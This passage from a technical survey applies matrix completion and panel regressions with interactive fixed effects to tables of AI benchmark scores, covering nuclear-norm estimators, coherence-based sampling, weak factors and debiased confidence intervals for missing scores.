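The corresponding bound on the overall relative error does not have the factor $\sqrt{\mu\log n}$. With 1,000 rows and $\mu=1$, that factor is about 2.6, so the guarantee for the worst cell is only slightly weaker than for the whole table. Both bounds go to zero as the noise does, unlike bounds that rely on spikiness or bounded entries.

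The proof compares the nuclear-norm solution with the solution of the factored problem, which is easier to analyse cell by cell. In simulations with 1,000 rows, rank 5 and 20% of cells filled, Chen, Chi and colleagues found that the two solutions typically differed by less than one part in ten million. In the same setting, the cap used by Negahban and Wainwright made almost no difference to the error. The one-round estimator of Koltchinskii and colleagues had a larger error throughout, and that error did not shrink as the noise decreased.

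The assumption about the condition number may be the hardest to accept for AI scores. If one general factor dominates and the others are weak, $\kappa$ is large. In the version of the theorem that lets $\kappa$ and $r$ grow, the required number of cells is multiplied by $\kappa^4r^2$. If the weakest factor's singular value is a tenth of the strongest's, the requirement is 10,000 times what it would be with equal factors. Chen, Chi and colleagues think this dependence probably comes from their method of proof. Removing the offsets first may reduce $\kappa$, but the size of the reduction has to be measured on real score tables. The bound also has unspecified constants, so it cannot serve as a confidence interval for a missing score.

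### Sampling matched to coherence

An evaluator who can choose which tests to run need not sample uniformly. Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2015), in *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*, show that the right choice of cells removes the incoherence condition altogether. They give each row and column its own version of $\mu$, called a leverage score:

$$\mu_i = \frac{n}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}u_{ik}^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{m}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_{jk}^2 .$$

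The largest of these is the usual incoherence parameter. In the noise-free case, minimising the nuclear norm recovers any rank-$r$ matrix with high probability if each cell's propensity satisfies

$$p_{ij} \ \ge\ \min\left\{c_0\,\frac{(\mu_i+\nu_j)\,r\log^2(n+m)}{\min(n,m)},\ 1\right\}$$

and also exceeds a negligible minimum. Leverage scores have a fixed average of 1, so the expected number of observed cells is about $2c_0Nr\log^2(n+m)$, however coherent the matrix is. For the matrix with one nonzero cell, this rule means observing the whole row and column that cross at that cell and almost nothing else.

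The rule is also close to necessary. For certain sets of leverage scores, Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues construct a matrix that no method can reliably recover if even one cell's propensity falls too far below this level. The result applies to sampling schemes that treat identical rows alike and identical columns alike, such as uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to entry size.

However, the leverage scores depend on the unknown matrix. When the models are incoherent and only the benchmarks are unevenly loaded, Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest running a random subset of the models on every benchmark. If each model is chosen with probability $(10\mu_0r/n)\log(2r/\delta)$, this gives the benchmarks' leverage scores exactly with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two factors, $\mu_0=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the subset contains about 88 models on average, regardless of the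 total number, so the method reduces the number of evaluations substantially only when the table has many more models than that.

For the general case they propose sampling in two phases. The first samples cells uniformly at random and uses them to estimate the leverage scores, and the second uses those estimates to choose the remaining cells. They did not prove that this works, but they tested it on 500 by 500 matrices of rank 5, with an exponent that controlled how unevenly the factors were spread. Sampling with the true leverage scores needed about $10n\log n$ cells, or 12% of the table, at every level of unevenness. The two-phase method needed about the same number up to moderately high coherence, while uniform sampling needed far more. It worked best with about two thirds of the cells sampled in the first phase, but choosing even the last 10% by estimated leverage helped markedly. When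 nearly all the information is in a few cells, the first phase misses them and the method fails.

The proof of the leverage result assumes that every observed score is exact, so the choice of cells can depend on the matrix without doing harm. If scores are noisy and a developer publishes only the runs that scored high by chance, the observed scores are biased, and collecting more of them in the same way does not help. Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that weighting the rows and columns inside the nuclear norm can partly compensate for an uneven observation pattern that is already fixed.

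## Panel regressions with interactive fixed effects

The theorems so far treat the low-rank matrix as the thing to estimate. Econometricians usually want something else, the effect of an observed variable on an outcome, and unobserved factors concern them because they distort that effect. Their model adds a regressor $X_{ij}$ to the factor model:

$$Y_{ij} = \beta X_{ij} + \sum_{k=1}^{r} f_{ik}\,w_{jk} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

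The regressor has a known value in every cell. Its coefficient $\beta$ is the change in the outcome for a one-unit increase in the regressor, with the factors held fixed. If there are several regressors, each has its own coefficient.

*Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects* (Bai, 2009) gives wages as an example. Workers have unmeasured skills, such as innate ability and perseverance, and the price employers pay for each skill changes over time. If abler people also stay in education longer, the estimated effect of education in a regression without the factors includes part of the effect of ability. Additive effects do not solve this, because subtracting each worker's average wage removes what the skills earn on average but not the changes in wages as skill prices change.

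The model translates to AI evaluation as follows.

| Panel regression | AI score matrix |
|---|---|
| Unit, such as a worker | Model |
| Time period | Benchmark |
| Outcome | Score, as a percentage or on the logit scale |
| Unmeasured skills of a unit (econometricians' "loadings") | Latent capabilities of a model (factors) |
| Prices of the skills in a period (econometricians' "factors") | Weights of the capabilities in a benchmark (loadings) |
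| Regressor | Training compute, release date or reasoning mode |
| Coefficient | Points per unit of the regressor, at fixed latent capabilities |
| Correlation of the noise over time | Correlation of the noise between benchmarks, for example because they share questions |

The factor model doesn't use the order of the years, so it doesn't matter that benchmarks have no natural order. Zeleneev and Zhang (2026) point out in *Tractable Estimation of Nonlinear Panels with Interactive Fixed Effects* that the two indices can stand for any two-way data, such as exporting and importing countries.

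The phrase "at fixed latent capabilities" is harder to translate. In a wage regression, it makes sense to hold ability fixed because ability is another possible explanation for educated workers' higher wages. But training compute raises AI models' scores by raising their capabilities. With capabilities held fixed, the coefficient on compute measures only what compute adds beyond the estimated capabilities, which could be close to zero even if compute drove all progress. The coefficient is easier to interpret for test conditions, such as the token limit or access to tools, because an evaluator wants to separate their effect from the model's capability.

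### Least squares and its local minima

Bai's estimator fixes the number of factors $r$ and minimises the sum of squared residuals over the coefficient $\beta$, the factors and the loadings together. Bai alternates between computing the best factors and loadings for the current $\beta$, using the $r$ largest terms of the singular value decomposition of $Y-\beta X$, and updating $\beta$ by ordinary regression with those factors and loadings held fixed. He cites a 1964 proof by Sargan that such iterations converge to a local optimum.

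A local optimum may not be the best one. After the best $r$ factors, the remaining sum of squares is

$$\sum_{k>r} d_k(Y-\beta X)^2 ,$$

where $d_k(\cdot)$ is the $k$-th largest singular value. This is the total sum of squares minus the squares of the $r$ largest singular values. Both are convex functions of $\beta$, but the difference between two convex functions can have several dips.

An invented table with three models and three benchmarks shows this. The outcome is 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the regressor is 1, 1 and 0.5 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The true coefficient is 0, and a single factor produces the 4. The singular values of $Y-\beta X$ are $|4-\beta|$, $|\beta|$ and $0.5|\beta|$. With one factor, the least-squares objective is the sum of squares of the two smallest, which is $1.25\beta^2$ for $\beta$ below 2 and $(4-\beta)^2+0.25\beta^2$ above it. The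 objective has its global minimum of 0 at the true value and a local minimum of 3.2 at $\beta=3.2$, where the factor fits the middle cell. An alternating search that starts at $\beta=3$ moves to 3.2 and stays there.

Moon and Weidner plot an example with 200 units and 200 periods in which the least squares objective with two factors has two local minima, and only one is near the true coefficient of 2. With one regressor, a search over a grid of $\beta$ values would find the better minimum, but grids become impractical as the number of regressors grows.

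### A convex objective

Moon and Weidner, whose paper first circulated in 2018, replace the fixed number of factors with the nuclear-norm penalty:

$$\min_{\beta,\,L}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(Y_{ij}-\beta X_{ij}-L_{ij})^2+\lambda\|L\|_* .$$

They write the penalty as $\lambda=\psi\sqrt{nm}$ for $n$ units and $m$ periods. The objective is jointly convex in $\beta$ and $L$, so every local minimum is global.

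For a given $\beta$, the best $L$ comes from subtracting $\lambda$ from the singular values of $Y-\beta X$, as in Soft-Impute. With this $L$, each singular value $d$ of $Y-\beta X$ adds $\tfrac12d^2$ to the objective if $d$ is below $\lambda$, and $\lambda d-\tfrac12\lambda^2$ if it is above. Ordinary regression without factors adds $\tfrac12d^2$ for every singular value, so a large factor would dominate the choice of $\beta$. Least squares with $r$ factors adds nothing for the $r$ largest singular values, which causes the extra local minima. The penalised version still counts large singular values, but their contribution grows only linearly.

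As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the estimated coefficient approaches the $\beta$ that minimises $\|Y-\beta X\|_*$, the nuclear norm of the residuals. Moon and Weidner propose this as a second estimator, which needs neither a penalty level nor a number of factors. They compare it to median regression, which resists outliers because it minimises the sum of absolute errors. Here the outliers are the large singular values that the factors produce. In the three-by-three table, the nuclear norm is $|4-\beta|+1.5|\beta|$, which is smallest only at the true value, $\beta=0$.

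This second estimator is useless for completing a table because its estimate of the latent part, $Y-\hat\beta X$, contains all the noise.

### Regressors that vary only by model

Training compute and release date have one value per model. So does reasoning mode, if each row of the table is a model in one fixed mode. Such a regressor repeats the same column for every benchmark, so it is a matrix of rank one, just like the contribution of a factor. Whatever coefficient one picks, an additional factor can make up the difference:

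$$\beta X + L = \beta' X + \big[L+(\beta-\beta')X\big].$$

The bracket has at most one more factor than $L$. If the number of factors is unknown, we therefore cannot use the data to distinguish $\beta$ from any other value $\beta'$. Bai's main consistency condition excludes regressors that vary along only one dimension, but Bai covers them later under a condition that involves the true factors.

The penalty settles the question by choosing the split between regressor and factors that has the smallest nuclear norm. This gives the true coefficient, in the limit of a small penalty, if the regressor differs enough from the factors. Let $P_F$ and $P_W$ be the projections onto the spaces that the factors and the loadings span, and let $M_F$ and $M_W$ be the projections onto what remains. For a single regressor, Moon and Weidner require

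$$\|M_F\,X\,M_W\|_* \;>\; \|P_F\,X\,P_W\|_* .$$

The part of the regressor that neither factors nor loadings can explain must be larger than the part that both can explain. For a rank-one regressor $X_{ij}=c_iz_j$ this becomes a simple rule. Let $\theta$ be the share of the sum of squares of $c$ that the factors explain, and $\phi$ the share for $z$ that the loadings explain. The condition is then $\sqrt{(1-\theta)(1-\phi)}>\sqrt{\theta\phi}$, which simplifies to

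$$\theta+\phi<1 .$$

Training compute is unlikely to satisfy this condition. Suppose scores, after subtracting each benchmark's average, depend on compute and one general capability. Since compute does not vary across benchmarks, $z_j=1$ for every benchmark, and $\phi$ is high whenever the benchmarks load on the capability to a similar degree. If the loadings have a standard deviation of half their mean, $\phi=0.8$. The condition then becomes $\theta<0.2$, which means a correlation below 0.45 between compute and capability. Using the penalty to estimate the effect of compute therefore means assuming that compute and general capability are only weakly correlated.

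One can work out the error when this assumption fails. Leave out noise, scale compute to a standard deviation of 1, and let $g$ be the root-mean-square contribution of the factor to the scores. If the coefficient is too high by $\delta$, the residual matrix has at most two nonzero singular values, and the calculation used for the two-by-two table gives

$$\frac{\|Y-\beta X\|_*^2}{nm}=g^2+\delta^2-2\delta g\sqrt{\theta\phi}+2|\delta|\,g\sqrt{(1-\theta)(1-\phi)} .$$

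When compute and capability rise together, the minimum is at

$$\delta=g\,\max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{\theta\phi}-\sqrt{(1-\theta)(1-\phi)}\right).$$

A regression without factors has an error of $g\sqrt{\theta\phi}$. For $g=10$ points, $\phi=0.8$ and $\theta=0.5$, that error is 6.3 points per standard deviation of compute, and minimising the nuclear norm halves it to 3.2. For $\theta=0.1$, the regression is still wrong by 2.8 points, while the nuclear-norm estimate is exact. So with one factor and no noise, the rule is almost necessary as well as sufficient. But $\theta$ depends on the factors, and we don't know how the scores split between the factors and the regressor, so we can't use the scores to confirm that the rule holds.

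Unpenalised model offsets $a_i$ can reproduce any regressor that varies only by model, such as compute, so its coefficient cannot be identified. An evaluator can still regress the estimated offsets on compute afterwards, but this measures an association and doesn't separate compute from other causes. The coefficient on a benchmark's age when a model comes out cannot be identified either, because that age equals the model's release date minus the benchmark's publication date, and the model and benchmark offsets absorb it completely.

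The offsets do not remove an interaction, such as compute multiplied by the share of mathematics questions in a benchmark, and it still has rank one after centring. With a single factor, $\theta$ is the squared correlation of compute with that factor, and $\phi$ is the squared correlation of the mathematics share with the loadings. Two correlations of 0.6 satisfy the rule, since $0.36+0.36=0.72$, but two of 0.75 do not.

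### Convergence and the follow-up steps

For low-rank regressors, Moon and Weidner prove that the error of both estimators shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\min(n,m)}$, provided that $\psi$ in the penalised version shrinks at that rate. The theorem requires the condition above to hold with a fixed margin, and the largest singular value of the noise to grow no faster than $\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$. It does not require strong factors, whose singular values grow in proportion to $\sqrt{nm}$.

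Regressors that vary across both rows and columns need a different argument. For the penalised estimator, they must not be able to approximate any matrix close to the space of the factors. The penalty $\psi$ must also shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{\min(n,m)}$, so that $\hat L$ does not fit the noise. Under these conditions, the error of $\hat\beta$ and the root-mean-square error of $\hat L$ are both of order $\psi$. The bound on $\hat L$ needs no incoherence condition because every cell is observed.

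These rates are slow. Least squares with strong factors has an error of order $1/\sqrt{nm}$, as Bai proved for panels whose two dimensions grow in proportion. For 100 models and 50 benchmarks, $1/\sqrt{\min(n,m)}$ is 0.14 and $1/\sqrt{nm}$ is 0.014. Moon and Weidner therefore use the convex estimate as a starting point and improve it in rounds:

1. Subtract $\hat\beta X$ from the outcomes and take the $r$ largest layers of the singular value decomposition as estimates of the factors and loadings.
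2. Remove from both $Y$ and $X$ everything that the estimated factors or the estimated loadings can explain, and regress what is left of $Y$ on what is left of $X$ to get a new $\hat\beta$.

If the starting error is of order $e$, the distance to the least-squares solution near the truth after $s$ rounds is of order

$$e\left(e+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\min(n,m)}}\right)^{s}.$$

In a square panel with $e$ of order $n^{-1/2}$, the distance is of order $n^{-1}$ after one round and $n^{-3/2}$ after two. The error of least squares is of order $n^{-1}$, so after two rounds the distance is negligible by comparison in a large panel. This result requires strong factors, and their number must be known or consistently estimated.

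Moon and Weidner set the penalty $\lambda$ from the data. They minimise the nuclear norm of the residuals, remove a generous number of factors from them, and set $\lambda$ to twice the largest singular value of what remains. They then count each singular value of the original residuals that is at least $2\lambda$ as a factor, and describe this multiple as somewhat arbitrary. In a 100 by 50 table with independent noise, a factor would be counted only if its typical contribution to a score were at least about as large as the noise in that score.

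Their simulations have two factors, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a regressor that depends partly on the same factors. The table gives the average error of the estimated slope over 1,000 repetitions.

| Units × periods | Regression without factors | Least squares, 2 factors | Minimum nuclear norm | Nuclear-norm penalty | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 25 | 0.238 | 0.051 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.070 | 0.053 |
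| 100 × 25 | 0.238 | 0.060 | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| 400 × 25 | 0.239 | 0.055 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.240 | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| 400 × 400 | 0.240 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.109 | 0.011 | 0.000 |

The convex estimates alone remove only part of the error. In a 100 by 100 panel, minimising the nuclear norm leaves an average error of 0.102 with a standard deviation of 0.010 across repetitions, so an interval of two standard deviations around the estimate would almost never contain the true slope. Two rounds of follow-up steps make the estimate match least squares in every row.

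The rows with 25 periods matter most for AI scores, because there are usually fewer benchmarks than models. In those rows, going from 100 to 400 units hardly changes any of the errors, and even least squares with the correct number of factors is still off by more than 0.05. Adding more models would therefore not make up for having few benchmarks.

### Weak factors

Like least squares, the follow-up steps perform poorly when factors are present but hard to detect. If a factor contributes $\kappa$ times the noise to a typical score, its singular value is about $\kappa\sqrt{nm}$ times the noise level, while the largest singular value of pure noise is about $\sqrt n+\sqrt m$ times that level. For a 100 by 50 matrix, these multiples are $70.7\kappa$ and 17.1, so a factor with $\kappa$ below about 0.24 does not stand out from the noise. Its influence on the outcome then stays in the residuals and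 biases the coefficient.

Armstrong, Weidner and Zeleneev (2022), in *Robust Estimation and Inference in Panels with Interactive Fixed Effects*, simulated panels of this size with one factor that also affected the regressor. The true coefficient was 0. Without any contribution from the factor, a standard test at the 5% level rejected the true value in 5.9% of 5,000 simulations. At $\kappa=0.15$, the average error was 0.068 and the test rejected the true value in 96.8% of simulations. At $\kappa=0.5$, the factor was strong enough for least squares to detect, and the rejection rate fell to 5.7%. They found the same pattern in simulations modelled on divorce rates in 48 US states over 33 years, a panel not much smaller than many AI score tables.

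Armstrong and colleagues start from a first estimate of the factors and a bound on the nuclear norm of its error. They then weight the outcomes to limit the bias that an error of that size can cause, and widen the confidence interval by the largest bias that remains possible. The user only has to supply an upper limit on the number of factors. At $\kappa=0.15$ this reduced the average error from 0.068 to 0.014, and the test never rejected the true value, but the interval was 0.30 wide, compared with 0.04 for the misleading one. They cite a proof by Zhu that no interval can stay valid under weak factors and also be as short as Bai's when the factors are strong, so some loss of precision is unavoidable.

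Weak factors are a realistic worry for AI scores, because specialised skills may add only a few points once the offsets account for general ability. However, the remedy does not help with compute or release date, because its assumptions exclude low-rank regressors.

Beyhum and Gautier (2019), in *Square-Root Nuclear Norm Penalized Estimator for Panel Data Models*, allow the latent part to be only approximately low-rank, with a remainder that may contain many factors that are not strong. They also make the penalty easier to set, by taking the square root of the sum of squared residuals:

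$$\min_{\beta,\,L}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}\,\|Y-\beta X-L\|_F+\frac{\lambda}{nm}\|L\|_* .$$

The solution is the same as with the ordinary penalty at level $\lambda\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the root-mean-square residual, so the level scales with the noise. For independent noise, $\lambda$ needs to exceed only about $\sqrt n+\sqrt m$, or 17.1 for 100 models and 50 benchmarks, whether a typical score is off by 1 point or by 5. To compute the estimate, Beyhum and Gautier alternate between regressing on $X$, shrinking the singular values by $\lambda\hat\sigma$, and updating $\hat\sigma$.

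### From complete panels to score tables

All of these results are mainly about the coefficient, and the basic theory assumes that every outcome is observed. Beyhum and Gautier give this as the difference between their problem and matrix completion. Bai's *Supplement to “Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects”* (2009) extends the approach to panels with gaps, using an iterative procedure. Moon and Weidner treat missing outcomes as a case of weighted least squares. Their guaranteed rate is slower in that case, and they assume that the gaps are unrelated to the noise.

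The theory also lets both dimensions grow. Bai explains that with many units but few periods, the largest layers of the singular value decomposition recover the factors only when the noise is uncorrelated across periods and has the same variance in each. Benchmark scores violate the equal-variance condition. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the sampling error of its score has a standard deviation of 9.1 points on a benchmark of 30 questions and 0.9 points on one of 3,000. With few benchmarks, an estimated capability could partly reflect the noise of the shortest test.

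When both dimensions are large, the noise may be correlated and uneven within limits. Bai bounds the total correlation of each benchmark's noise with that of all the others. Several benchmarks that draw on the same questions would make this assumption less plausible, and the estimator might treat their shared noise as a capability. Unequal or correlated noise also gives the least-squares coefficient a bias as large as its standard error, for which Bai derives a correction. *Regularized Quantile Regression with Interactive Fixed Effects* (Feng, 2021) combines the nuclear-norm penalty with quantile regression, which includes median regression and is less sensitive than least squares to occasional wildly wrong scores. This method does not need the number of factors in advance, but its guaranteed convergence rate for the coefficients is slower than that of unpenalised methods when there are few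 regressors.

### Bounded scores

A linear model also does not account for scores being bounded between 0% and 100%. If a capability raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1, an AI model scoring 50% rises to 73%, but one scoring 95.3% rises only to 98.2%. One factor on the log-odds scale can therefore look like several factors in percentages.

Zeleneev and Zhang combine the regressors and factors in an index $\eta_{ij}=\beta X_{ij}+L_{ij}$ and assume the outcome follows a known distribution that depends on the index. This covers logit and probit models for yes-or-no outcomes and Poisson models for counts. The logit version fits benchmark scores if we treat each score as the number of correct answers out of a known total. The estimator minimises the negative log-likelihood plus a nuclear-norm penalty on $L$, which is again a convex problem.

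The penalty shrinks the estimate, so a second step drops the penalty, fixes the number of factors, and runs gradient descent from the first estimate. This is harder to justify than in the linear case because the unpenalised objective is convex only in a neighbourhood of the true values, and that neighbourhood gets smaller as the panel grows. The first estimate has to be inside it, and the rate Moon and Weidner had proved for nonlinear models, an error of order $\sqrt\psi$, was too slow to ensure this. Zeleneev and Zhang prove a faster rate and show that the final estimate matches the global maximum-likelihood solution in large panels. They tested the method on panels of up to 1,000 by 200.

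The likelihood gives longer benchmarks more weight, so a score from 3,000 questions counts for more than one from 30. It assumes that outcomes are independent given the factors and regressors. For a model with a true rate of 80% on 1,000 questions, the implied standard deviation of the score is 1.3 points. If differences in prompting between evaluators move scores by more than that, the fit will give long benchmarks too much weight. The theory again assumes a complete panel and strong factors, and the results on the distribution of the final estimate exclude regressors that vary only by model.

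## Confidence intervals after nuclear-norm estimation

The follow-up steps in panel regression remove shrinkage from a coefficient. A confidence interval for a missing score needs a similar correction to the estimated matrix. An interval's coverage is the percentage of repetitions, each with new sampling and new noise, in which it contains the true value.

### How shrinkage lowers coverage

Suppose a complete table has 100 models and 50 benchmarks, with the offsets removed. One factor adds or subtracts 6 points in every cell, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The factor's singular value is $6\sqrt{5000}=424$. The largest singular value of the noise alone is about $2(\sqrt{100}+\sqrt{50})=34$, so $\lambda$ must be at least 34 to remove the layers that are only noise.

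With $\lambda=34$, the estimate in every cell moves towards zero by $34/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.48 points. By a formula given below, the random error in a cell has a standard deviation of 0.35 points. An interval that allows for the random error alone extends 0.68 points either side of the estimate and contains the true value 71% of the time.

More data does not improve coverage. If only a share $p$ of the cells holds scores, the smallest adequate $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt p$. The shrinkage is $\lambda/p$, so it is proportional to $1/\sqrt p$. The random error is too, so coverage stays at 71% as $p$ changes. In a square table with one evenly spread factor, the bias is $\sqrt2$ times the standard deviation at every size. Larger penalties make coverage worse. For an $n$ by $n$ table of this kind, coverage is 58% with $\lambda=2.5\sigma\sqrt{np}$ and 6% with $\lambda=5\sigma\sqrt{np}$.

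### Adding the shrinkage back

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Inference and Uncertainty Quantification for Noisy Matrix Completion*, correct the estimate as follows:

1. Fit the nuclear-norm estimator to get $\hat L$.
2. In each observed cell, add the residual divided by $p$. This gives $\tilde L=\hat L+\frac1p P_\Omega(Y-\hat L)$, where $P_\Omega$ puts zeros in the empty cells.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of $\tilde L$ and keep the $r$ largest layers. Call the result $L^{d}$.
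4. Report $L^{d}_{ij}\pm1.96\,s_{ij}$ as the 95% interval, where $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation given below.

To see why the second step works, suppose that $\hat L$ is 1 point too low in a cell and $p=0.2$. The cell has a score one time in five, and the step then adds five times the residual, so the average correction is 1 point. This argument treats $\hat L$ as independent of which cells are observed, although it is estimated from the scores in those cells, and much of the proof deals with that dependence. The second step also multiplies the noise in observed cells by five. The third step removes most of this noise because the noise is spread over all the layers, while the signal is in only $r$ of them.

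The correction has a simpler form. At the minimum of the penalised problem, the residuals must balance the penalty:

$$P_\Omega(Y-\hat L)=\lambda(\hat U\hat V^\top+W).$$

Here $\hat U$ and $\hat V$ hold the fitted row and column patterns, and $W$ is a matrix at right angles to them whose singular values are at most 1. If the fit has exactly $r$ layers, with singular values $\hat D$, then

$$\tilde L=\hat U\left(\hat D+\frac{\lambda}{p}I\right)\hat V^\top+\frac{\lambda}{p}W .$$

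The first term contains the $r$ largest layers, because no singular value of the second term exceeds $\lambda/p$. Debiasing therefore keeps the fitted patterns and adds $\lambda/p$ to each of their singular values.

In the four-by-four example with one missing score, $\lambda=5$ and $p=15/16$, so debiasing adds 5.33 to the singular value. This gives about the same estimate as refitting the singular values by least squares, and the same error in the patterns remains. The theory guarantees only for large tables that such errors are negligible.

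Debiasing also improves prediction. For an $n$ by $n$ table, the total squared error of $L^d$ approaches $2nr\sigma^2/p$, and Chen, Fan and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can do noticeably better. Without debiasing, the shrinkage from $\lambda=2.5\sigma\sqrt{np}$ adds about $6.25\,nr\sigma^2/p$, about three times the random error. They recommend the debiased estimate even to users who do not need an interval.

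### The variance of a missing cell

The variance of the debiased estimate for model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is approximately

$$s_{ij}^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\left(\sum_{k=1}^r v_{jk}^2+\sum_{k=1}^r u_{ik}^2\right).$$

The first sum reflects uncertainty about the model's factors. It contains the benchmark's pattern entries because the estimate multiplies the factors by the benchmark's loadings, so an error in the factors matters more when the loadings are large. The second sum reflects uncertainty about the loadings, where an error matters more when the model's factors are large.

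The two sums average $r/m$ and $r/n$ for a table with $n$ models and $m$ benchmarks. A typical variance is therefore

$$r\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{\text{scores per model}}+\frac{1}{\text{scores per benchmark}}\right).$$

With 100 models, 50 benchmarks, a fill rate of 20%, three factors and $\sigma=2$, each model has about 10 scores and each benchmark about 20. The variance is $12\times(0.1+0.05)=1.8$, and the interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.6 points. Quadrupling the number of models at the same fill rate narrows the margin only to 2.3 points, because each model still has about 10 scores. An evaluator can reduce the 0.1 term only by running the model on more benchmarks.

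This interval is for the true value $L_{ij}$. A newly measured score also contains noise, so an interval for that score needs a variance of $1.8+4=5.8$ and extends 4.7 points on either side. A held-out test compares predictions with measured scores, so it should use the wider interval.

The formula also requires $\sigma$, and estimating it from residuals on the scores used for fitting gives too small a value. The table in this example has 1,000 scores, and a three-factor fit uses 441 degrees of freedom. If the fit is by least squares, the average squared residual is about 56% of $\sigma^2$. Using this average in place of $\sigma^2$ would lower the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 86%.

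### When the normal approximation holds

The theorem of Chen, Fan and colleagues assumes the following:

- Each cell holds a score with the same known probability $p$, independently of the other cells.
- The noise is normal and independent across cells, with the same variance in each.
- The matrix has exactly rank $r$, and the analyst knows $r$.
- The matrix is incoherent and well-conditioned enough that $np\ge C\kappa^8\mu^3r^3\log^3n$.
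- The weakest factor stands above the noise, with $d_{\min}\ge C\sigma\sqrt{\kappa^8\mu\,rn\log^2n/p}$.
- The pattern entries of the model and the benchmark are not all close to zero.

The constants $C$ are unspecified, but even with $C=\kappa=\mu=1$, three factors, 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the fourth condition requires about 8,900 scores per row, and each row has only 1,000 cells. Doubling the condition number multiplies the requirement by 256. Chen, Fan and colleagues expect that a better proof would weaken this dependence.

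Their simulations suggest the same. On random 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of rank 2 or 5, with 20% or 40% of the cells filled, the average coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 92.3% (rank 5, 20% filled) to 94.6%. They also hid cells at random in a table of daily temperatures at 1,400 weather stations over one year. Coverage was 83% with half the cells filled and 91% with nine tenths filled. They suggest that the temperatures are only approximately low-rank and that their noise may be correlated. Both could also be true of AI scores.

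Unequal propensities cause a different error. Suppose one benchmark has scores for 40% of the models and another for 10%, and the analyst uses the overall fill rate of 25% as $p$. The second step then adds, on average, 160% of the required correction for the first benchmark and 40% for the second. An analyst who knew the propensities could rescale each residual correctly. Choi and Yuan have built intervals for some non-random patterns of missing scores.

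Benchmarks of different lengths violate the assumption of equal noise. Using a single $\sigma$ for the whole table makes intervals too narrow for short benchmarks and too wide for long ones. This is one reason to use intervals built for AI evaluations.

The last condition in the list may fail for an all-round model on a benchmark that mainly measures general ability. After the offsets are removed, the model and the benchmark can both have pattern entries near zero. The error is then close to a product of two normal variables, which is not normal. Chen, Fan and colleagues warn that this is hard to detect from the data.

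### Gaps and averages

Users of a score table often care more about the gap between two models than about either score. Separate intervals for the two scores don't determine an interval for the gap, because the errors are correlated. Xia and Yuan (2019), in *Statistical Inferences of Linear Forms for Noisy Matrix Completion*, give intervals for weighted sums of cells, $\sum_{ij}T_{ij}L_{ij}$, whose weights $T$ satisfy certain conditions.

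They divide the scores into two halves and estimate the matrix from each. They correct each estimate with the rescaled residuals of the other half, project both results onto their $r$ leading row and column patterns, and average them. Because each correction uses scores that played no part in the estimate being corrected, the argument for the second debiasing step now holds exactly. Swapping the halves lets every score contribute to both estimation and correction. The residuals on the other half can also be used to estimate $\sigma$, which avoids the problem with fitted residuals.

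For the gap between models $a$ and $b$ on benchmark $j$, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\left(2\sum_k v_{jk}^2+\sum_k(u_{ak}-u_{bk})^2\right).$$

With one evenly spread factor, 100 models, 50 benchmarks, a fill rate of 20% and $\sigma=2$, each estimated score has a variance of 0.6. Treating the estimates as independent would therefore give the gap between two models on the same benchmark a variance of 1.2. The correct variance is 0.8 if the models have the same amount of the factor, because the error in the benchmark's loading cancels, and 1.6 if they have opposite amounts, because that error doubles.

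For the gap between the two models' averages over all benchmarks, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\left(2\sum_k\bar v_k^2+\frac1m\sum_k(u_{ak}-u_{bk})^2\right),$$

where $\bar v_k$ is the average of pattern $k$ over the benchmarks. Here the offsets have to stay in the matrix. If the analyst removes them and the remaining patterns average zero, the gap lies entirely in the offsets and the formula says nothing about it. But keeping the offsets raises the condition number. In the invented table of four models it is $228.7/8.7$, or about 26, and Xia and Yuan assume that it stays bounded as the table grows.

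Their method works with any initial estimator whose largest error in any cell becomes small compared with the noise. How quickly this error shrinks does not affect the final precision in large tables. They also assume uniform random sampling, incoherence, a known rank and a sufficiently strong weakest factor. The noise must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, but it need not be normal. In simulations with 2,000 rows and columns, rank 3 and about 14% to 17% of the cells sampled, the standardised errors closely followed a normal curve, even with uniformly distributed noise.

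Splitting the data is a bigger problem in a small table. With 50 benchmarks and a fill rate of 20%, each initial estimate would use only about five scores per model. The theorem also assumes the weights $T$ are fixed in advance, so it does not cover a comparison chosen because the estimated gap looked large.

### Least squares after the penalty

*Inference for Low-Rank Models* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) uses the nuclear norm only to find patterns. Applied to a score matrix, the method fits the penalised estimator to one group of models, extracts the benchmark patterns, and uses them in least-squares regressions for the models left out. These regressions have no penalty, so they estimate how much each pattern contributes without shrinking the estimate. The final estimate is approximately normal in large samples without a separate debiasing formula.

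The errors in the benchmark patterns come from the first group of models, so they are independent of the noise in the second group's scores if noise is independent across models. A faulty answer key could violate this assumption by changing the scores of many models at once. An earlier paper, *Inference for Heterogeneous Effects using Low-Rank Estimation of Factor Slopes* (2018), also uses sample splitting to avoid complications from correlated errors.

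| Method | How it removes shrinkage | Does it split the sample? | Main assumption about noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Fan and colleagues | Adds rescaled residuals, then projects to rank $r$ | No | Independent and normal, with equal variance |
| Xia and Yuan | Adds rescaled residuals from the other half, then projects | Yes, by scores | Independent, with equal variance and light tails |
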